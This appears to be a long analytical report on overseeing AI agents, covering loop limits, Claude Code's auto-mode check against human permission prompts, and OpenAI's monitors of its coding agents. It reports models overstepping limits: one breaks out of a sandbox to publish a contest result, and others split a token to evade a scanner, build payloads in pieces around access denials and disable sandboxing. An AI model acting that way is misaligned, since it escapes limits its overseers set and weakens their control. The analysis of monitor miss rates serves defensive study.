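1 / (1 − *p*).

That makes 10 messages if *p* is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. If *p* is 1, every message gets an answer and the exchange never ends by itself.

A turn limit of 20 messages would end the conversation after ten minutes. It would also interrupt the two agents if they were arranging rooms, meals and transport for a party of forty, which might easily take thirty messages. The interruption does less damage if the agent passes the conversation to a member of staff at the limit instead of dropping it. The software also has to count messages per correspondent, or the agents could restart the count with a new subject line.

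With a budget, the exchange ends sooner than the length of the messages suggests. Suppose each message is 100 tokens long and an agent rereads the whole conversation before replying. Message number *n* then uses 100*n* tokens, and the first *N* messages together use

100 × *N*(*N* + 1) / 2.

If each agent may use 250,000 tokens a day, the exchange ends after 99 messages, or about 50 minutes, because the agency's agent has too few tokens left for the hundredth. The messages contain only 9,900 tokens of text, but the agents have used 495,000 to read and write them. Both agents have used nearly all their tokens on pleasantries, so other customers get no answer until the next day. The same limit would also stop an agent from reading a very long contract, even though it had done nothing wrong.

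A rule that blocks an agent's third identical message would end the exchange in under three minutes, when the agency's agent tries to send "Thank you" for the third time. But if an agent asks every morning whether a payment has arrived, the rule would also block its question on the third day. OpenClaw can test for repeated tool calls, but the test is off by default because strict settings "can block legitimate repeated calls", according to OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* (2026). A later edition gives defaults of ten repetitions for a warning and twenty for a block, and recommends the test mainly for smaller models.

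A test for identical messages would never trigger if the hotel's agent and the agency's agent phrased their thanks differently each time. It would not have caught Ash and Flux either, because they kept finding something new to discuss. OpenClaw also has a guard, on by default in that later edition, that checks the first three tool calls after certain compactions. It aborts the run only if the tool, the inputs and the results are all identical. An agent working through an inbox gets a different result each time, so this guard would probably not have stopped Yue's agent.

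A better rule for the hotel would be to answer only messages that ask for something. The exchange would then end with the booking confirmation, cutting off only the thanks. This rule would not have stopped Ash and Flux, whose instructions required a question in every message. Whoever starts a conversation like theirs can set an end date, and the software can enforce it even if both agents are still asking questions.

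## Permission prompts in Claude Code: human reviewers compared with an automated check

A stop command can't bring back an e-mail that an agent has already deleted, so irreversible actions need a check beforehand. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to show a permission prompt before it ran a command or changed a file, and the user approved or rejected the action. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews risky actions in the user's place. In August it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and defended the change with an experiment on how well people answer permission prompts.

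### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

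The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected only 6 that auto mode let through.

These figures also give a rough idea of what a person adds to the automated check. Both caught 137 commands and neither caught 110. Auto mode missed 116, so adding a tester who clicks through prompts would have caught only 6 more. Testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 at their overall rate, so the commands that got past auto mode were probably harder for people too.

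Testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Even early in a session, testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the poor result, and regular breaks would not have made them good reviewers.

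### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells the product it was testing and wanted to make auto mode the default. The choice of commands alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, but some features of the experiment favoured the automated check.

The testers were paid to work in an artificial environment, so they had less reason to read a command that would delete a database than an engineer whose customers depend on it. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful, though apparently not by much. The swapped command presumably had little to do with what the tester had asked for, which would make it easier to catch with a check that compares actions with requests. The deletion at PocketOS, by contrast, was the agent's attempt to solve a problem it ran into during its task.

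Anthropic also doesn't report a false alarm rate from the experiment for either the testers or auto mode. That rate matters because a check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones but also stopped all useful work.

The experiment compared auto mode with people's ordinary responses to permission prompts, and it had no group of experts who reviewed each command slowly. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant prompts do not make people safe, but notes that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got past auto mode and wants more independent confirmation.

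Anthropic also has data from real sessions, which partly addresses the objection about artificial projects. An AI model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

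But users chose their own mode. If they followed Anthropic's advice, the manual sessions contained more work on live systems, where any mistake is serious. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions only, so the rate of harm in ordinary use could differ in either direction.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from the 93 per cent that Anthropic reported in March. This doesn't prove that nobody reads the prompts. If 10 of 10,000 proposed actions were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of the actions. Users who approve 97 per cent reject 300, which could include all ten harmful ones. But people who rejected 3 per cent of prompts at random would have the same approval rate, which is why the swapped command was a useful test.

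Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39 per cent of those that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work. A rejected plan is not necessarily dangerous, since the user may only want a different design, but the rejection rate suggests that people do read some of what the agent shows them.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, offers a possible reason. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions on what to do but only 20 per cent of those on how to do it. A plan mostly concerns what the user wants, which she can judge best. A permission prompt usually concerns a detail she has left to the agent and may have no opinion on.

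According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed permissions or turned off prompts for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Without auto mode, these sessions would probably run with no check.

### How auto mode decides

Most actions never reach the second model. Claude Code allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and search. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control. Shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and calls to external services go to the second model, unless the user has set a narrow rule that permits them.

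The check reads the user's messages and the commands that the agent has run or proposes to run. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the check's decision, for example by claiming that the user had agreed to a command. It also removes the results of tool calls, because an attacker may have planted instructions in a file or web page (prompt injection). A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious. In Anthropic's tests, giving the check the explanations and results made it worse at catching agents that exceeded their instructions.

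If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, this restriction prevents the check from determining whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since given the check some of the facts it needs, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved changes that a command would destroy.

The check first makes a quick decision, leaning towards blocking. If the result is to block, the same model reads the case again and reasons through it before making the final decision. In the March tests, this second reading cut false alarms from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent but raised misses from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

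Some prohibitions, such as the one on sending private data to an outside destination, apply even if the user asks for the action. The user can override others with a specific request. Anthropic's documentation uses the example of force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of a project's code. The request "clean up the repo" does not authorise it, but "force-push this branch" does.

The PocketOS agent ran in Cursor, but these rules would probably have let it open the file with the token, because reading a file changes nothing. The deletion command would have gone to the check. The check's input would not have shown that the volume held live data or where the token came from, but it would have included a request for a routine task in staging and a command to delete storage. That mismatch is a good reason to block the command, although auto mode would not necessarily have done so.

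When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer method and not to work around the block. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Without such a limit, a persistent agent might eventually get a harmful command through. Suppose each new version of the command has an independent 17 per cent chance of passing. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

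1 − 0.83^10 ≈ 84 per cent.

Handing over after three blocks in a row lowers this to 1 − 0.83³, or about 43 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, because the check may keep recognising the same dangerous command, so the true figures could be much lower.

The handover also requires a person to be present. When Claude Code runs without a user interface, it ends the process when it reaches the limit. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, singles out scheduled routines as a risk because they run with every credential connected to the account and, where auto mode is available, the automated check approves their actions.

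### Ten harmful actions in ten thousand

In March Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. It also collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Auto mode let about nine of them through, a miss rate of 17 per cent. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The sample includes only actions that an employee rejected or someone flagged afterwards, so it contains no harmful actions that everyone overlooked.

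If 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, these rates give

harmful actions caught: 10 × 0.83 ≈ 8
harmful actions missed: 10 × 0.17 ≈ 2
false alarms: 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40.

Only about one block in six therefore stops anything harmful. If every block interrupted a person, she would soon learn that most blocks are mistaken, much as the staff at Knight Capital had learned to ignore automatic emails. In auto mode, the agent usually makes one more attempt after a false alarm, and the user may never notice.

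In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to force-push. It also sometimes treated one approval as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions to correct this, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

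Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on this kind of problem in April, in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 prompts for jobs in software operations. Each made the user's goal clear but left open which systems the agent could touch, how far the effects could spread or how risky the work was. The agent's responses included 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decision on each with a reference answer. The overall miss rate was 81.0 per cent.

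The figure is higher mainly because the prompts were deliberately ambiguous, whereas Anthropic's 52 cases came from everyday work. Ji and colleagues therefore regard the two results as compatible. Agents also often caused harm by editing a file inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check. These edits explain only some of the misses, because the check also approved most of the harmful actions it did examine.

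| Reviewer | Harmful actions in the test | Source | Missed out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers answering prompts | Dangerous commands swapped into a session | Anthropic, August | 8.6 |
| Auto mode | The same commands | Anthropic, August | 1.1 |
| Auto mode | Real cases in which Claude exceeded its instructions | Anthropic, March | 1.7 |
| Auto mode | Actions after ambiguous prompts | Ji and colleagues, April | 8.1 |

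Only the two rows from August compare reviewers on the same commands. Nobody gave the ambiguous prompts to human reviewers, who might have done badly too. However, a person who wrote the request knows what she meant.

A company's own miss rate depends on how its employees write instructions. If a quarter of the harmful actions followed requests as vague as those in the April test and the rest resembled Anthropic's real cases, auto mode would miss

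0.25 × 81 + 0.75 × 17 = 33 per cent.

Employees who name the branch, database or folder they want changed may therefore reduce the risk without any change to the software.

Anthropic has strengthened auto mode since these tests. It worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After the changes, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. But the attacks were deliberately malicious, and detecting them better may not help when a request is vague.

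Another evaluation, by Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09 per cent when Claude ran with permission checks bypassed, so the models resisted nearly all attacks on their own and there was little room for the check to improve the result. The results for OpenAI's Codex are better evidence that an automated reviewer can help. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03 per cent of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access and 5.83 per cent when it used its automatic review mode.

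Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop another attack, in which a software package includes instructions for the agent to fetch files with a helper program before running its tests, and the program then steals the user's data. The command looks like normal preparation for the task, so nothing obvious would lead a tired user or an automated check to reject it.

### What experienced users do

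Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the February study mentioned earlier, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything itself in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the agent's work from one user message until it stops.

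Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, and should instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. The data supports the first recommendation better than the second.

Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing damage was not one of the main categories, though some corrections may have prevented it. Users also had little time to intervene, since half of all turns ended within about 45 seconds.

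The rise in interruptions may have other causes. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more input, and Claude Code's old default encouraged new users to approve actions one at a time, which left them less to interrupt. Privacy rules prevented researchers from reading the sessions, so an AI model sorted the reasons for interrupting.

Claude Code sometimes stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps only when the agent recognises that it is unsure, which the agent at PocketOS apparently did not.

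### Losing the skill to oversee

Approval fatigue may pass after a night's sleep, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" in more lasting ways as well.

The argument starts with the demands on the user. She has to pursue her own goal while following the agent's plan, judging its actions as an expert would, and thinking about what might go wrong. When there is more material than she can read, she relies on shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests. She then can't easily switch to slow, critical thinking when a dangerous command appears.

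Meanwhile she gets out of practice, like Bainbridge's plant operators. Mitchell and colleagues add that a beginner who learns a job with an agent may never acquire the skills. An expert can also rely too much on the agent just outside her field, for example when an experienced programmer uses one to write in an unfamiliar language.

Training could create a feedback loop, even if no developer intends it. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign that a model did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, training on those approvals may favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Users would then have even less reason to read closely, and their next approvals would be even less reliable.

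Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that people review prompts badly, but each tester completed only one session, so it didn't measure whether people lose skills over months. Mitchell and colleagues base their claims about lasting effects on research into other kinds of automation, programmers' accounts of their own work, and early studies of AI users. One of those studies found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is rather different from checking commands. Mitchell and colleagues also present the training loop as a risk, not as something observed in a product.

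Anthropic's session data suggests that losing expertise would matter. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15 per cent of those with expert users ended in verified success, compared with 4 per cent of those with novices. The data compares different people at one point in time, so it does not show anyone getting worse. An employer could test for decline by measuring how well the same engineers spot dangerous commands when rested, at the start and end of a year, and comparing those who use agents heavily with those who don't.

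Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine's user judges a page it has returned, whereas an agent's user must authorise an action within a plan that is still unfolding. They accept that better tools would help, but argue that users still need the attention and skill to question the explanations they are given.

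### Better prompts or fewer prompts

Mitchell and colleagues propose asking people for fewer decisions and giving them more help with each one. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, so the reviewer can see how they relate. Before an important approval, the software could ask the reviewer what assumption the approval rests on, or have her write down her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation. They also suggest breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI.

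Prompting only for irreversible actions would considerably reduce the number of prompts. In Anthropic's February study, an AI model classified 0.8 per cent of tool calls on the company's public programming service as irreversible. If the same share applied to Claude Code, 80 of every 10,000 actions would be irreversible. Reviewing those 80 for two minutes each would take a person 2 hours and 40 minutes, while glancing at all 10,000 for five seconds each would take almost 14 hours. With roughly ten actions per user message and four messages in a typical session, the 80 prompts would be spread over about 250 sessions, or about one every three sessions. Approval fatigue should then be much less of a problem.

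The software would have to identify which actions are irreversible, and that can depend on facts outside the command. The prompt would also have to include those facts, for example that the PocketOS volume held live data.

An employer can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting known errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. Anthropic used the same technique in its experiment by swapping in a dangerous command. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of dangerous commands would miss three canaries in a row 0.1 per cent of the time. One who catches 13.6 per cent would miss all three about 64 per cent of the time, so three misses in a row are strong evidence that a reviewer needs a break or retraining. The same records could also be used to monitor employees, and reviewers may learn to look for planted errors instead of real ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge both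 kinds of risk.

The argument for replacing human reviewers with an automated check is that it examines every command equally thoroughly, no matter how many came before. It also allows long unattended runs with some checking still in place. The evidence from August clearly favors it for someone who would otherwise approve nearly everything. The experiment is much weaker evidence against well-designed prompts, because no group of testers saw only a few prompts, each with an explanation of the consequences.

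If Mitchell and colleagues are right about skill, users who no longer review ordinary actions will be less prepared when auto mode returns a difficult one to them, a drawback of replacing people that the experiment did not measure. The automated check may also share weaknesses with the agent, as the shop manager Seymour Cash did with Claudius. In March, Anthropic ran the check using Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family as the agents it was checking.

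A company can combine the two by using auto mode for routine work and requiring a person's approval for a short list of serious actions. Claude Code supports this with "ask" rules, which force a permission prompt even in auto mode. These rules match the text of a command, so they can miss the same action written differently. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule for commands beginning with "git push" misses a push that has an extra option between "git" and "push". OpenClaw's list of stop phrases had the same kind of gap. When the approval has to be reliable, Anthropic recommends a small program that inspects the whole command. For actions that nobody should be able to approve, it recommends a "deny" rule in the company's central settings.

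## OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

Claude Code's auto mode checks an action before it happens, so it has to decide quickly and with little information. For the coding agents its own employees use, OpenAI has a monitor that reads the whole trace after the agent has finished. By then the monitor has far more information, but it can no longer prevent any of the agent's actions.

OpenAI disclosed the monitor in March 2026. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the company built it with its GPT-5.4 Thinking model and uses it across its standard internal deployments. The coding agents need close monitoring because they can access some of the company's systems, read the code and documentation behind its safeguards, and sometimes try to change those safeguards.

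The monitor looks for behaviour that conflicts with what the user wanted or with OpenAI's security and compliance rules. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, it assigns the case a category and a severity, and alerts staff to anything suspicious. Staff read only the conversations it flags, and OpenAI argues that this limits how much of their colleagues' work they see.

The monitor receives the user's messages, the agent's replies and written reasoning, and every tool call with its result. The agent's explanations and the tool results, which auto mode's check does not receive, could mislead the monitor, but they also give it more evidence. An agent that deletes a log to free up space and one that deletes it to hide a failed test may run the same command, and only the surrounding text shows the difference. However, OpenAI reports that written reasoning has become a less dependable signal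 in newer models.

### Seven alerts a day

In five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of traces. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because employees had provoked misbehaviour as a test. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues its own plan.

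A thousand alerts in five months is about 7 a day. If a reviewer needs half an hour for each, roughly the time it takes to read the Magentic-One log described earlier, reviewing them all would take three and a half hours a day. One person could do it, and OpenAI has two teams that look at these cases.

If the monitor were slightly less accurate, reviewing its false alarms would take a whole department. Suppose its false alarm rate were 0.4 per cent, the figure Anthropic measured for auto mode in March. Ten million traces, a cautious reading of "tens of millions", would then produce 40,000 false alarms in five months, or about 270 a day. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 135 hours a day, which is full-time work for 17 people. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's figure is for single tool calls, and a trace may contain hundreds.

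The reviewers would also have little reason to stay attentive. If 100 of the 10 million traces contained serious harm and the monitor caught 90 of them, only about one alert in 445 would be real, compared with one block in six in the auto mode example.

OpenAI's monitor raised a moderate alert on at most one trace in 10,000, so its false alarm rate at that level was no higher than 0.01 per cent, even if every alert was mistaken. That is impressive if the monitor is good at telling harmful traces from harmless ones. But a company can also get few alerts by setting the threshold so high that the monitor misses some real harm, and the alert rate alone doesn't show which is the case.

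### What employees did not report

OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported through internal channels, and found others that might have escaped notice. These results do not establish the monitor's miss rate, because employees can report only what they notice.

In an invented example, 200 traces contain harmful behaviour. In 40 of them the behaviour is obvious, perhaps because a file the user needs has disappeared. In the other 160, nobody would notice it without reading the trace. Employees report 20 of the obvious cases. The monitor catches all 40 obvious cases and 40 of the hidden ones. It has therefore flagged every case that employees reported and 60 that they did not, but it has missed 120 of the 200, or 60 per cent.

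The number of reports also matters. Even if employees reported a random sample of the harmful traces, a monitor that caught 20 out of 20 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI acknowledges it cannot yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on open-ended real traffic without more targeted tests. The latest monitor scored perfectly in a separate evaluation in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI notes that this exercise is in several respects easier than monitoring real work.

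The absence of alerts at the highest level is similarly hard to interpret. If five cases that warranted such an alert had occurred, a monitor with a 50 per cent chance of catching each would have missed all five only 3 per cent of the time, but one with a 10 per cent chance would have missed them all 59 per cent of the time. An agent that was scheming would presumably try to keep its chance of being caught low.

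OpenAI could have people read a random sample of the traces that the monitor passed, but harmful traces are probably so rare that this would take a lot of work. If reviewers read 3,000 traces and found nothing, they could be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 was harmful. But 10 million traces could still include up to 10,000 harmful ones. To bring that limit down to 100, reviewers would have to read 300,000 traces, which would take 150,000 hours at half an hour each.

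Planting known cases takes much less work, and OpenAI's testers already do it. To calculate a miss rate, the company needs both the number of tests they ran and the number that set off an alert. That rate would apply only to the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought of.

Less than 0.1 per cent of traffic, mainly from custom or local set-ups, is also outside the monitor's coverage, and OpenAI says it is working to close the gap. If the same share applied to traces, up to 10,000 in every 10 million could go unmonitored. Engineers with unusual set-ups probably also do unusual work, so the unmonitored traces may well differ from the rest.

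### What can still change after the action

The 30 minutes start when the session ends, so the delay in detecting a harmful action also includes the rest of the session. If an agent does something harmful ten minutes into a three-hour session, the responsible staff may not learn of it for another 3 hours and 20 minutes. The agent in the earlier cloud example wasted $40 a minute on rented machines, and at that rate the delay would cost $8,000. OpenAI accepts that a faster review would be more useful for security and hopes eventually to check actions before the agent takes them.

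Reviewing an agent's actions after the fact can still help when a mistake doesn't cause damage right away. If an agent copies an access key into a public file, the security team may be able to cancel the key before a stranger finds it.

Monitoring can also prevent later incidents. In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and assembled a payload in small steps, none of which looked obviously wrong alone, before it settled on an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI investigated, found that its standing instructions to the agent had encouraged this behavior, and reworded them. The new wording affected every later session, whereas a permission prompt would at best have blocked this one agent. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

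OpenAI concluded from such cases that its agents can be too willing to work around restrictions to reach the user's goal, especially when the wording of a request encourages them to. It found no evidence that the agents had motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

### A model that kept trying

Reviewing a session after it ends is much less useful when a model works for days, and a persistent model has more chances to find a way around its limits. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes both problems in an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The same model had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős.

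When earlier models reached the limits of their sandbox, a closed environment that keeps an agent away from outside systems, they usually gave up and returned to the user, but this model often looked for a way out. In one evaluation, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a method that significantly improved the result. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions, which ask participants to submit results publicly on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its submission.

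OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the idea, and OpenAI could not take it back. Six successive record-setting entries cite the submission, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced when another company tested the model on the contest. The hour of searching gave much more warning than the nine seconds at PocketOS, and a monitor following the session could have used that time.

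In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to retrieve them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and had its program rejoin them while running. It explained this both to the user and in its reasoning, but the scanner did not detect the split token because it only checked for a particular string of characters.

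OpenAI paused internal access to the model after incidents like these.

### Judging a whole sequence

OpenAI now argues that checking whether the rules allow each action is no longer enough, and that a monitor must also assess what outcome a series of actions is working towards. For example, an agent preparing a company newsletter might open a list of salaries, compress the file, give it the name of a photograph and upload it to the public website. Each action is ordinary on its own, and the upload, checked alone, would look like a photograph going where the company's photographs usually go.

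Judging actions one at a time also produces more false alarms as runs get longer. With a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent per action, a harmless run of 200 actions has a

1 − 0.996^200 ≈ 55 per cent

chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. A monitor that understands what the run is for could let many of these actions pass.

Monitoring a long run takes a lot of compute, though, because the monitor has to take earlier steps into account. In a run of 1,000 steps of 500 tokens each, a monitor that rereads everything after every step processes about 250 million tokens. Rereading after every 50 steps reduces this to 5.25 million, but the agent may take up to 50 more steps before the monitor can detect a problem. A company could have the monitor reread more often just after the agent meets a restriction, since both incidents above escalated at that point.

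### The new safeguards and their test

OpenAI's new monitor follows a session in real time and can pause it when the model seems to be bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It then alerts the user, who can inspect the session and let the work continue if the alarm was false. The March system alerted a safety or security team instead. The user knows better than a security team what she asked for, but she also wants the result, and after several false alarms she may start clicking "continue" as readily as people approve permission prompts. OpenAI describes the first version as deliberately conservative and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

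The company had also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It trained them to remember better, which kept them within bounds for longer. Summer Yue's agent may have deleted her e-mail because of a similar weakness. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new evaluations and made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see where the monitor had intervened.

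To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity, but it gives no figures. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, because its choices vary and the reconstructed environments were imperfect. The replay also used failures that OpenAI had studied while designing the safeguards, so it is weaker evidence of how well they would catch unfamiliar ones.

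In one case the monitor missed, the model started a second copy of Codex with approval prompts and sandboxing switched off, which it did not need for its task. In another, it looked for a missing resource by logging in to other machines belonging to the same user, and tried but failed to reach some that belonged to other employees. In a third, every command was hanging, so the model issued one that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran. If OpenAI rated this as minor because nothing happened, luck is partly responsible for the rating. The case would be more reassuring if the machine had held only the model's own work.

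OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. That statement applies to this deployment and not to the attack on the AI company Hugging Face that July, which the next section covers.

### Choices the user never heard about

Both of OpenAI's monitors look mainly for agents that break rules. An agent can also spoil work without breaking any rules, by making a choice that the user would have wanted to make herself. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can find such choices and point to the evidence for them. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, appeared in October 2026 and has three sets of 100 software engineering examples.

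- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted four or five requirements from the description of a finished program. The monitor has to discover which important features of the program the description no longer mentions, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions.
- SilentSwap leaves the description intact but changes five behaviours in the program, in ways that its existing tests do not detect. For example, a program that should accept only exact answers might now accept answers with a similar meaning.
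- FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had decided. In one, the agent's clean-up put saved data at risk when the user wanted to keep it. The monitor reads the session up to the objection, names the decision that the user should have been asked to confirm, and cites one or two passages as evidence.

On the original FeedbackTrace sessions, the eight models tested had average scores of 0.26 to 0.51 out of 1 for naming the right decision, with half a point for a partly correct answer. They cited at least one of the right passages in 34 to 55 per cent of sessions. They had an advantage over a monitor in real use, because their instructions stated that every session contained a decision to find.

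Averaged over three of the models, the share of sessions with a correct passage fell from 67 per cent in the shortest third to 42 per cent in the longest third. The groups contain different sessions, so length may not be the only reason for the drop.

In a further test, Sun and colleagues gave the same three models 100 sessions, half of which contained such a decision, and asked only whether there was anything the user ought to know. The models read each session either in its original form or after a program had grouped every request with the actions and replies that followed. The paper calls the grouped version an evidence-grounded behaviour graph.

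| Model | Form of the session | Flagged when the user should know | Flagged when there was no need |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Original | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Reorganised | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | Original | 50% | 40% |
| Kimi K3 | Reorganised | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | Original | 46% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | Reorganised | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna flagged nearly every session, so its alerts gave the user almost no information. The other two models did little better than chance on the original sessions, and the gap of ten percentage points between them could also be due to chance, since each group had only fifty sessions. Reorganising the sessions clearly improved both models' results. Even the best false alarm rate, 16 per cent, would be far too high for a company with millions of traces, but a programmer with five sessions a day might accept it, because it would mean less than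 one unnecessary alert a day.

Most of the failures were errors of judgement. Sun and colleagues examined the decisions that three models missed in FeedbackTrace and found that the model had the necessary evidence every time. In the two tests on program code, the model had the evidence in roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the failures. So a monitor can have the complete trace and still not understand what matters in it, much as the shop agents did not use facts they had in their context.

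The models might have done better with more reasoning, since Sun and colleagues ran six of them without any and the other two with only a little. OpenAI's March monitor uses a reasoning model and looks for more blatant behaviour, so these scores are not an estimate of its miss rate.

### Finished results with a fault inside

Sun and colleagues also built a review step into Codex and tried it on five research tasks adapted from problems documented in real projects. In one, the agent had to choose between versions of a program that sorts items into categories. The highest-scoring version got 90 of 120 test items right, compared with 86 for the original. Its score came partly from 80 extra training examples, 8 of which were altered copies of test items. Without the review, Codex recommended this version and reported an improvement of 3.33 percentage points. With the review, Codex traced where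 the extra examples came from, told the user about the overlap and kept the original. Each task ran only once with the review and once without, so the five cases illustrate what such a review can do but don't show how reliably it does so.

Someone who looked only at the score would have accepted the better version, just as the biologists would have accepted the average speed an agent calculated from a single fly. Passi and Singh describe another fault from the same laboratory that is even harder to see in a finished result. The task is to label each frame of a video by whether a walking fly's leg is on the ground or in the air. The agent calculates the leg's speed, smooths out the noise and applies a threshold, labelling the leg as on the ground below 20 millimetres a second and in the air above that.

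The agent may have to pass data between two programming languages, Python and MATLAB. Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. If the agent overlooks this, every label is off by one frame. The code runs without an error message and the graph still looks plausible.

A summary figure can be correct even when many of the labels behind it are wrong. Suppose, for example, that each step takes ten frames and the leg is in the air for four of them. If the labels are one frame late, the first frame of every swing is labelled as standing and the first frame after the swing is labelled as moving. Two labels in ten are then wrong, but the share of time the leg spends in the air still comes out at the correct 40 per cent.

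The lead researcher starts with a plot of the fly's left and right legs rather than trying to follow everything the agent does. The legs should alternate when the fly walks, and if they don't, something has already gone wrong. He also likes the threshold because he can see it as a line on the graph and compare it with the signal, which would be harder with a trained classifier. Passi and Singh recommend that developers design agents for this kind of checking by showing a few signs that matter for the task instead of a scrolling log of everything.

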